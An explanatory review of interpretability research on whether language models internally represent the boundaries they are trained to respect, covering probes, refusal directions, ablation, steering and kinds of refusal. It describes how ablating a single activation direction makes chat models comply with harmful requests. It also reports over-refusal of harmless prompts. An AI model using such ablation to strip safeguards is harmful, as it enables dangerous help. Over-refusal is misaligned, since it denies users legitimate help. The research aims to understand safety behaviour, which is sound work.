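# Do language models internally represent the limits they are trained to respect? The interpretability evidence

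## What it means for a model to represent a boundary

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or emptying someone else's bank account. A model's *boundary* is the line between what it has learned to do and what it has learned to decline. Anyone can trace this boundary from outside by sending requests and noting which ones the model refuses. Interpretability researchers try to find out what inside the model produces that pattern, which is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as the attempt to explain a model's behavior from what the model has learned, whereas ordinary testing covers only outputs.

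Two models can refuse the same thousand test prompts for different reasons. One may have an internal state that tracks whether a request would do harm, while the other may simply react to words like "bomb". Those refusals don't distinguish the two models, but the models will respond differently to a harmful request in bland language or a harmless one about bath bombs. Asking whether a model "represents" its boundary is roughly asking which kind of model it is, though people use the word in several senses.

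### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer uses the token's list, x, and the lists of earlier tokens to compute a result, f(x), and adds it to the list, giving x + f(x). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

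Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the *residual stream* and compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. A layer's output stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So if an early layer encodes information about a request and a late layer uses it to start a refusal, that information passes through numbers that researchers can record.

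An *activation* is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one piece of text. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate these activations, along with everything in the model that reads or writes them, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry to stand for "forbidden". Researchers look instead for a *direction*, a vector in activation space along which some property of the input or the response varies. This approach relies on the working assumption that properties line up with directions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among several assumptions that critics have attacked,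 along with the assumptions that a concept has only one representation and that this representation stays the same across contexts.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting *base model* continues documents, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a typical sequence of fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the first two steps, with 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning. Safety data is a small part of the mix. One of the safety datasets, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs.

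A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes how such pairs can teach refusal. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the "chosen" answer and the unsafe one the "rejected" answer. The training mix also includes ordinary instructions with ordinary replies, because the safety data pairs short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model trained on that data alone could satisfy its training by refusing short tasks. No pair contains an explicit rule, so the model has to infer whatever it learns about the boundary from examples.

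Training has a large effect on behavior. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench at several stages of its training and had another model judge the answers. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of its answers, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the final Instruct version. Nearly the whole change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. But 61% of the base model's answers gave no harmful help even before any safety training. Some of those may just be useless continuations, though *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models do refuse some harmful instructions outright.

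### Four senses of "representing a boundary"

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Saying that the model represents the boundary could mean any of four things.

They could mean that the model **recognizes the forbidden category**, so that some internal state tracks whether a request is for something harmful. A model could have such a state and still answer the request. They could also mean that the model **decides to decline**, so that some internal state determines whether the reply will be a refusal. "Decides" doesn't imply deliberation here. A suspicious keyword could in principle trigger this state even in a model that has no state tracking harm.

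A model might also **place the line** between safe and unsafe requests. It can perfectly distinguish questions about nerve agents from requests for cake recipes and still behave erratically near the boundary. Only close cases show where the line falls, so the evaluations in *Olmo 3* include a test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that mimic their wording. A model that declines to say how to "kill" a stuck computer program has put the line in the wrong place, an error known as *over-refusal*.

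Finally, someone might mean that the model **holds a rule it can state**, such as "I don't help with chemical weapons". Behavior cannot establish this, as Yetman (2025) shows in *Representation in large language models* with the example of Maha, who drives an unfamiliar route to collect the children from school and brings them home. She may have used a map, or she may have taken every right turn out of habit, in a town where that happens to lead to the school. In the second case, her driving conforms to a rule that she does not represent, whereas acting *in virtue of* a rule requires representing it. Similarly, a model whose refusals fit "never help with chemical weapons" might represent that rule, or it might just have habits that happen to match it. Being able to state the rule is a separate matter. On Yetman's account, a representation need not be open to introspection, so a rule could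 guide refusals even if the model could not state it. A model could also recite a policy that its refusals do not follow.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An experiment that contrasts clearly harmful prompts with clearly innocent ones cannot show where the line falls, since it has no prompts near the line. It also cannot separate harmfulness from the decision to refuse, because a safety-trained model refuses almost all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the innocent ones. Later experiments found a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction, but they needed harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

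### Three conditions for a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". In that sense, every model trivially represents its boundary, because some intermediate activation must cause the refusals. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three of their widely accepted criteria into experiments on language models. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and expects experiments to satisfy them to varying degrees.

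**Information** is the weakest of the three. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nothing in the tree reads them. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h the activation, H(Z) the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the activation. The usual test is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read the property off activations and then has to do so on examples it has not seen. A probe's average error, on the scale known as cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(Z | h), and so a good probe guarantees a minimum of information. If half the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least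 0.8 bits about harm.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on artificial tasks and found that they encoded properties the tasks did not require. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied as random noise. A complicated probe may also pick out features that the network never uses, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. Simple probes reduce that risk, but their failure proves little, because the information may be present in a form they cannot detect. A successful probe may also be detecting a related property instead of the intended one. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes separated true statements from false ones but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, with some scoring below chance. A "harm" probe could similarly be detecting violent vocabulary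 rather than harm.

A model represents a boundary only if it uses the information about that boundary in its activations. Researchers test this by changing the activations and watching the output. *Ablation* removes the component of the activations along a direction to see what behavior stops, and *steering* adds a direction to see what behavior starts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to refusal in 13 open chat models and found a direction in each that passed them, as reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

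Harding's version of the test requires the intervention to reduce information about the property being tested while leaving information about every other property roughly unchanged. Otherwise the output might change because the intervention damaged something else. No experiment fully meets this requirement, because one activation carries information about many properties at once, so researchers have to choose which properties to control for. When two properties are closely enough correlated in the training data, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents, in which case no choice of controls will help. This may be true of harm and refusal, which are very closely correlated in a chat model's training.

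The least obvious condition is that a representation must be capable of **misrepresentation**. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information about a thing's causes, which is always true. A broken thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a freezing room is wrong because its function is to indicate temperature. A rock that warms in the sun cannot be wrong, because it has no such function.

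The condition answers Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says any theory of representation has to face. Suppose an internal state switches on for harmful requests and also for some harmless ones that sound harmful. The state could mean "harmful" and sometimes be inaccurate, or it could mean "harmful or harmful-sounding" and always be accurate. The correlations fit both interpretations equally well. The state's function, including what later parts of the system use it for, favors "harmful".

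Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake in the output. The researcher shifts the internal state toward the true value, changes nothing else, and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If shifting the state toward "noun" corrects the output, that explanation was right. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a tiny network that compares pairs of inputs. It describes a case in which an internal state marks two different inputs as the same and the network then gives the wrong answer.

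Yetman rejects this last condition. A driver who stays on the highways can use a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, so accuracy alone does not explain success, and error alone does not explain failure. Yetman's own list keeps the information condition and divides use into three parts: the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior across many situations, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. This is a fair argument against making misrepresentation part of the definition, but error cases are still useful as evidence. They are close to indispensable for studying refusals, because they are the prompts on which harm, wording and refusal do not coincide. For example, if a model refuses a harmless question and the state that normally tracks harm reads high, the model has misrepresented the request. A low reading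 means that the model got the category right and something else caused the refusal.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries. Harmful prompts produce activations that average (3, 1), and harmless prompts produce activations that average (1, 1). The *difference in means* is the one average minus the other:

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

The difference vector has length 2, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction (1, 0). In this model, harmful and harmless prompts differ on average only in the first entry. The second entry might represent anything else, such as the language of the prompt.

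The simplest probe puts a threshold halfway between the averages and labels a prompt harmful if the first entry exceeds 2. A new prompt with the activation (2.8, 0.5) comes out as harmful. To steer, one adds the difference to the activation of a harmless prompt, so that (1.2, 0.9) becomes (3.2, 0.9). If the model now refuses the harmless request, its later layers respond to the first entry. To ablate, one works out how much of an activation lies along the unit direction and subtracts that much. For (2.8, 0.5) the amount is 2.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.8, and

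(2.8, 0.5) − 2.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.5).

If the model had refused this prompt and now answers it, the refusal depended on the first entry. The second entry does not change, which is the ideal under Harding's clause about other properties. In an error case, the model might represent the question about killing a stuck program as (2.7, 1.1) and refuse to answer. Moving the first entry to the harmless average gives (1, 1.1), and if the model then answers, it had misrepresented the question as harmful.

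Researchers also need to compare directions with each other, for example one from harmful and harmless prompts and one from refused and answered prompts. They can use *cosine similarity*, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the harmful-minus-harmless difference were (1, 0) and the refused-minus-answered difference were (3, 4), whose length is 5, their cosine similarity would be 3/5, or 0.6, so the two directions would partly overlap.

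Cosine similarity is much less informative for raw activations. In the toy model, the harmful and harmless averages have a cosine similarity of 0.89, although they lie on opposite sides of the threshold, because both contain the same large shared part. The similarity can be even higher in real models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that most pairs of activations from different trials in Google's Gemma 3 had cosines between 0.997 and 1.000. Subtracting one average from another removes the shared part and leaves what differs.

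Ablation gives (0, 0.5), but harmless prompts average 1 on the first entry. It has therefore moved the harmful prompt past the harmless ones, to a place where no ordinary prompt may ever land in this model, instead of making it look harmless. This flaw matters for every experiment of this type. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that typical activations lie far from zero, so zero does not mean that a property is absent. Ablating to zero made one of their models produce nonsense. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value for the model. A common alternative, *mean ablation*, substitutes an average over some reference set of inputs.

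An intervention can also produce a sensible answer for the wrong reason, which is harder to notice than nonsense. Suppose the toy model's later layers refuse whenever the first entry exceeds 2, but also contain an unrelated quirk that blocks refusals whenever that entry falls below 0.5. No ordinary prompt triggers the quirk, but ablation does, so a researcher who sees the refusals stop cannot tell which mechanism was responsible. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, even simple ones that act along a single difference in means. They call such a shift harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, though which label applies depends partly on what the researcher wants to claim. *Right Answer,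 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants such pathways in a pretrained model, where they have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Researchers can then know which interventions mislead and score methods that try to detect them.

Researchers can also compare the edited activations with natural ones. In the Gemma 3 experiments, the edited activations kept between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, and unedited activations vary in length by about as much. The edited activations also kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, but this is weak evidence that they remained natural, because activations from unrelated trials in this model have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

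## The refusal direction

Most research on this question starts from an experiment that Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024. A forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), had previewed the result. The experiment covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers needed open models, which anyone can download, because they had to record and change activations, which outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT.

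### How the researchers found it

For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful prompts from existing safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran the model on both sets, recorded its activations and computed the difference in means. This difference varies from one part of the network to another, so they had many candidate directions.

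The researchers used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates. They looked for a direction that stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. This method favors directions that control refusal, whatever those directions represent. Because the researchers chose the direction for its success on these 64 prompts, they needed fresh prompts to test it.

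### Removing and adding the direction

The ablation test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark with topics such as malware, fraud and disinformation. The unmodified models refused most of these requests, but with the direction ablated they refused almost none. In one model, the share of replies that counted as refusals fell from 95% to 1%. Ablation had this large effect even though it removes only one of the thousands of dimensions in these models' activations.

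For the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. One model that normally listed the health benefits of yoga when asked now declined and called yoga dangerous. In another case, a model refused to list verbs, calling the request illegal and unethical.

The addition test is cleaner than the ablation test. Adding the difference in means to a harmless prompt's activation shifts it by exactly the gap between the harmful and harmless averages, so its component along this direction ends up about where harmful prompts normally lie. Ablation sets that component to zero, which may not be a value that either kind of prompt normally produces.

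### Necessary and sufficient

The two tests support different causal claims. A direction is *necessary* for refusal if the model stops refusing without it, and *sufficient* if adding it makes the model refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same distinction for patching and point out that neither claim implies the other. They use two simple circuits as examples, and both examples also apply to refusal.

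On the prompts tested, removing the refusal direction ended refusals and adding it to harmless requests caused them, so it was both necessary and sufficient. It therefore does not behave like one of several joint requirements or one of several interchangeable triggers. If a model refused only when two internal signals were present, one for a dangerous topic and one for bad intent, removing either would end the refusal, but adding just one to a harmless request would do nothing. If either signal could trigger a refusal alone, adding one would be enough, but removing it would make no difference to prompts that also carried the other.

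The restriction to the prompts tested matters because every one of them was a request to a chat assistant. If refusal also requires some internal state that all such requests share, the harmless prompts already had it, so the addition test could not have shown that it was needed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress a similar limit on patching experiments, where a positive result concerns only what differs between the two sets of prompts.

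A probe cannot establish either claim, because it can succeed on information that the model never uses. Ablating such information would leave the refusals in place. But ablation might also stop refusals just by damaging the model. The addition test makes that explanation much less likely. If the direction had nothing in particular to do with refusal, adding it might produce nonsense or a worse answer, but we would have no reason to expect a fluent refusal to discuss yoga.

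*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example of what an experiment can and cannot establish. If an intervention changes how often a model refuses, researchers have found something that controls refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that it is *the* refusal mechanism, because the model may have other ways to produce the same behavior. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the method had established. Verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" often suggest the stronger claim, and Arditi and colleagues use "mediated" in their paper's title.

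Joshi and colleagues also hold that to show a component is necessary, one has to show that the model would have responded differently to a given prompt without it, not just that there is an average effect over many prompts. This is easier for language models than for most things scientists study, since a researcher can run the same prompt through the same model with and without the direction. One still has to decide what else should stay fixed between the two runs. Their point about other routes is harder to answer, because testing 100 requests can't rule out a route that the model didn't use for any of them.

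A direction can be both necessary and sufficient for refusal without representing harm. Cutting the nerve to a leg muscle stops a person from kicking, and stimulating it produces a kick, but the nerve does not carry the person's reasons for kicking. A model may likewise refuse in several steps, such as processing the wording, classifying the request in some way, selecting a refusal and writing "I cannot". Any step that every refusal must go through would pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency. The direction could therefore belong to an early step and track harm, or to a late one and track only the form of the reply.

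### Harm and refusal in the same vector

The choice of prompts makes it impossible to tell whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because the model refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues even filtered out harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. This filtering is sensible for getting a clean contrast between refusing and answering, but it removes the cases needed to distinguish refusal from harmfulness.

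A toy model shows why the two tests don't solve this. Suppose the first entry of each activation tracks harm and the second tracks refusal. Harmful prompts that the model refuses average (2, 1), and harmless prompts that it answers average (0, 0). The difference in means is

(2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1),

which mixes the two properties. Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with the pure harm direction, (1, 0), and 0.45 with the pure refusal direction, (0, 1).

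Suppose the later layers ignore the first entry and produce a refusal whenever the second exceeds 0.5. Adding the difference to a harmless prompt at (0.1, 0.1) gives (2.1, 1.1), so the model refuses. Ablating the same direction from a harmful prompt at (2.2, 0.9) gives roughly (0.1, −0.2), so the model answers. The direction passes both tests and its larger component is harm, yet harm plays no part in this model's refusals. If the later layers instead produced a refusal whenever the first entry exceeded 1, both tests would give the same results.

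This problem also affects attempts to check the refusal direction by comparing it with others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.977 between a refusal direction and a harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at the end of the user's request. The two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the conclusion that refusal follows harm close to tautological at that position. Within the model's written reasoning, where the two directions are less entangled, the similarity was 0.49.

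The refusal direction may also reflect properties other than harm and refusal. Requests for malware and requests for recipes differ in topic and vocabulary, and a difference in means includes every property on which the two sets differ on average. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen3 model, though it studies a different kind of refusal, in which the model says it does not know the answer. The raw difference in means included the topics of the questions and how current those topics were. A probe on the same model found something narrower, mostly the words that open a refusal.

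Some evidence suggests that the direction is related to harm. Arditi and colleagues found that it also separates harmful from harmless prompts in base models. This would be hard to explain if the direction only produced an assistant's refusals, because base models have not yet been trained as assistants. But base models do refuse some harmful requests, and the two sets of prompts also differ in topic, so the finding makes the harm interpretation more plausible without establishing it. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning is unclear, and they present their work as an existence proof. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect on the model's behavior, not necessarily what it represents.

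### Counting refusals by their phrases

The refusal rate is the share of replies that contained at least one phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals worded differently, and it can misclassify a reply that apologizes but then helps.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labeled 50 replies from a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and compared their labels with the results from such a list of phrases. The list flagged no answers as refusals, but it caught only 36% of the actual refusals. A language model trained to classify replies caught 84%. The 2024 experiment used an older type of model, whose refusals were probably more formulaic, so the list should have worked better there.

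Missed refusals would make ablation look more effective than it was, because a model that kept refusing in unusual words would seem to have stopped, but they would make addition look less effective, because some of the refusals it caused would go uncounted. Only the ablation result could therefore be exaggerated by this error, and for that test Arditi and colleagues also used a separate model to judge whether each reply was harmful. If ablation had only changed the wording of the refusals, this judge would have continued to rate the replies as safe. Instead, it rated many more of them as unsafe, which shows that the ablated models had begun to comply.

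In the addition test, which is scored by phrase count, a direction that only made "I'm sorry, but I cannot" a likely opening would score very well, because the rest of the reply would tend to follow from the opening. The probe direction in the Qwen3 model appears to be of this kind. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* interprets it as a late commitment to a refusal opening and leaves open whether it is the same direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

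### Two readings of the yoga reply

The model that declined to list the benefits of yoga gave the reason that yoga is dangerous. If this reason is taken at face value, the added vector strengthened the internal state that normally tracks harm, later layers processed the request like a request for a weapon, and the model described yoga accordingly. The direction would then come close to meeting Harding's third condition for a representation, since the model would have *misrepresented* yoga as harmful. But the researchers caused this error, and a natural error would be better evidence.

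The reply could also be an excuse. If the vector only made the model start to refuse, the model would still have to continue after writing that it cannot help, and refusals in its training data usually continue with something about danger, law or ethics. It would then call yoga dangerous even if its internal assessment of yoga had not changed.

The reply about verbs has two possible explanations. The vector may only make the model refuse, in which case the claim of illegality is an excuse. Or the vector may carry the property "illegal", in which case adding it could make anything register as illegal, even a list of verbs. Either explanation would account for both replies. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the altered model a question that it would answer one way if the vector made it refuse and another way if the vector made it judge a request harmful. Later experiments of this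 kind found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

The experiment gives strong evidence that these models have an internal state that determines whether they decline a request, which is one of the four senses of representing a boundary. It gives weaker evidence that they recognize the forbidden category, because the same vector may encode both that recognition and the decision to decline. It cannot show where a model's boundary lies, since requests about yoga and requests for malware are both far from it.

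The experiment also covered only refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a safety direction left other refusals partly in place, such as refusals of requests too vague to answer. The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024. Reblitz-Richardson and Yang and colleagues found that removing one direction still ends refusal in some newer models but not in others, and in at least one reasoning model, refusal also depends on the reasoning the model has written out.

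## Whether all refusals share one representation

Besides declining dangerous requests, a chat model may reply that it cannot listen to a recording, that a question leaves out something it needs, or that it doesn't know the answer. One internal state may produce all these replies, or each kind may have its own, in which case "the boundary" refers to several things that only look alike from outside. Since Arditi and colleagues published their refusal direction, other researchers have asked whether it is the only direction that controls refusal, and whether it also controls refusals unrelated to harm.

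### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from averages. Each direction had to pass both the addition test and the ablation test without changing the model's other replies. Many did, and they filled regions of activation space that the researchers call *concept cones*.

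Combining an arrow pointing east with one pointing north, in any non-negative amounts, gives every direction between east and north. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, and adding an arrow pointing up would make it three-dimensional. The amounts can't be negative because an arrow pointing west might work against refusal. In a refusal cone, the in-between directions also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

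Perpendicular directions are independent only within a layer, because ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged there but can change it in later layers. Suppose an activation is (2, 2) and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second, giving (2, 3). If a researcher ablates the first entry, the layer receives (0, 2) and the second entry stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They identified a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the ordinary difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

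They therefore defined a stricter property, *representational independence*. Two directions have it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this definition. Ablating any one of them reduced refusals more than ablating a random vector did, though each further direction had a smaller effect. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one. Text alone also moved the activations along at least one of these directions, so its effect doesn't depend on a state that only an artificial edit can reach.

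Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but the independent directions in real models could instead be separate inputs to one decision, such as signs of violence and signs of illegality. Suppose that in a toy model, harmful prompts average (2, 2), harmless prompts average (0, 0), and the later layers refuse whenever the two entries add up to more than 2.5. Ablating either entry of a harmful prompt leaves a total of 2, so the model answers. Adding 3 to either entry of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Every direction between the two also passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. The two entries need not affect each other, yet the model decides whether to refuse from their sum alone.

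Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target replies in every search, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions researchers must add or remove together to control refusal reliably. For refusals of harmful requests in two small models, one direction was enough, and further directions brought little improvement. Different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This agrees with both earlier results, because a single direction is enough, as Arditi and colleagues found, and several different directions can each serve as that one.

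### Refusing on command

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to danger. They told the models to refuse every request, and one model declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop these refusals.

Directions computed for general refusals did no better. Even with five of them ablated, one model kept refusing, while the other's replies became less coherent. Wang and colleagues infer that general refusals have a more complex geometry, but their method allows another explanation. They computed the safety directions from activations at the end of a prompt and the general directions from activations at the end of a reply. By then the model has already refused, so the general directions may not capture whatever led to the refusal.

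The failure of the safety directions doesn't have this weakness. It is perhaps to be expected, because a model that refuses on command is also following an instruction, and may rely on the same internal states as it does when following other instructions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues made a broader comparison, using four existing datasets to cover 11 kinds of request that a model should decline or tends to decline. Six involve safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two ask for things a text model can't do or treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last covers over-refusal, in which models decline harmless requests. For each kind, they computed a difference in means from 32 such prompts and 32 benign ones. They studied three models with 7 to 9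 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families.

In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and refusals of incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had cosines of 0.95 or more. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfill or understand.

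Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average from the same pool of benign prompts, and that alone can produce a cosine similarity of 0.5. Suppose hate-speech prompts average (1, 0, 0), incomplete requests average (0, 1, 0) and benign prompts average (0, 0, 1). The three averages have nothing in common, but the two differences, (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Cosines near 0.5 are therefore weak evidence about whether these refusals share a component, and the case for sharing has to come from interventions.

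Topic is another possible confound, since hate speech and requests to transcribe audio concern different subjects. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that the prompts for every kind of refusal spanned many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and then recomputed the directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. For example, Gemma's original response to a prompt about human taxidermy was that it is illegal, but its response under steering was that, as an AI, it cannot do things in the real world. The directions from four of the six rewritings shifted the reasons for refusal as intended.

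### Steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each of the 11 directions on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except along the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

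The reason the model gave did change. One prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model replied that it is an AI and can't steal. The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it couldn't understand the question, and the one for professional advice made it add that it is not a lawyer. According to a language model's classification of Gemma's replies, three of the safety-related directions produced only safety or ethical reasons, while two of the others produced only claims of inability. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which often gave safety reasons even when the direction came from another kind of refusal.

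Joad and colleagues describe refusal under steering as a single control knob. The experiment does show that a push along any, or nearly any, of these directions is enough to make the later layers produce a refusal, even for a prompt that would not normally get one.

Steering a model into refusing does not show that the unsteered model uses one state for every refusal. Several different states could each lead to refusal. Steering along a direction can show that it causes refusal, but not which requests activate it in normal use, because the researcher changes the activations regardless of the prompt. The boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers depends on which requests move the activations, in which direction and how far, which steering does not test.

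The similarity is also partly a ceiling effect. Once a model refuses nearly everything, the directions' refusal rates can't differ much, even if the directions themselves do. At a lower strength, the direction for help with crimes still made Gemma refuse every prompt, but the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 94% of the harmful prompts and only 47% of the benign ones.

### Removing the safety direction

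Ablation reveals differences between kinds of refusal that strong steering hides. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, it stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes. For each of four other kinds of request (incomplete, indeterminate, beyond its abilities, or addressed to it as a person), it still refused 34% to 45% of those it had refused before. The other two models' refusal rates for these four kinds were also mostly between about 30% and 50%. However, the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behavior, so the other models' rates are not before-and-after comparisons.

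Removing a safety direction stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals, but some survived. This suggests that non-safety refusals depend partly on that direction and partly on something else.

In a second test, on a common pool of prompts, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped at most about a seventh of Gemma's refusals, even though adding any of them caused refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a much broader effect. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, since one of the 11 directions itself came from general safety prompts. At the least, these directions are sufficient for refusal in Gemma without being necessary for most of its refusals.

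Over-refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless prompt, may be even more separate. Joad and colleagues measured how activations differ from those on answered harmless prompts, both for refused harmless prompts and for refused harmful ones. The two differences had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10, which is lower than one would expect, at least where the activations carry the decision to refuse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that over-refusals spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, and that their direction only partly matches the general refusal direction. Much of the usual refusal direction may therefore track something about harmful prompts instead of refusal itself.

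### Shared and specific features

To look for smaller components, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, which split an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered. Any two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. The rest belonged to one or a few kinds, and some seemed to track narrow categories such as anonymous threats, requests to transcribe audio or demands for exact predictions.

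This fits the idea of a shared core with specific additions, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The lists of 1,000 features may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and most of the comparisons again use the same pool of benign prompts. Steering along the average of the top ten features also increased refusals, which is better evidence that some of these features affect refusal.

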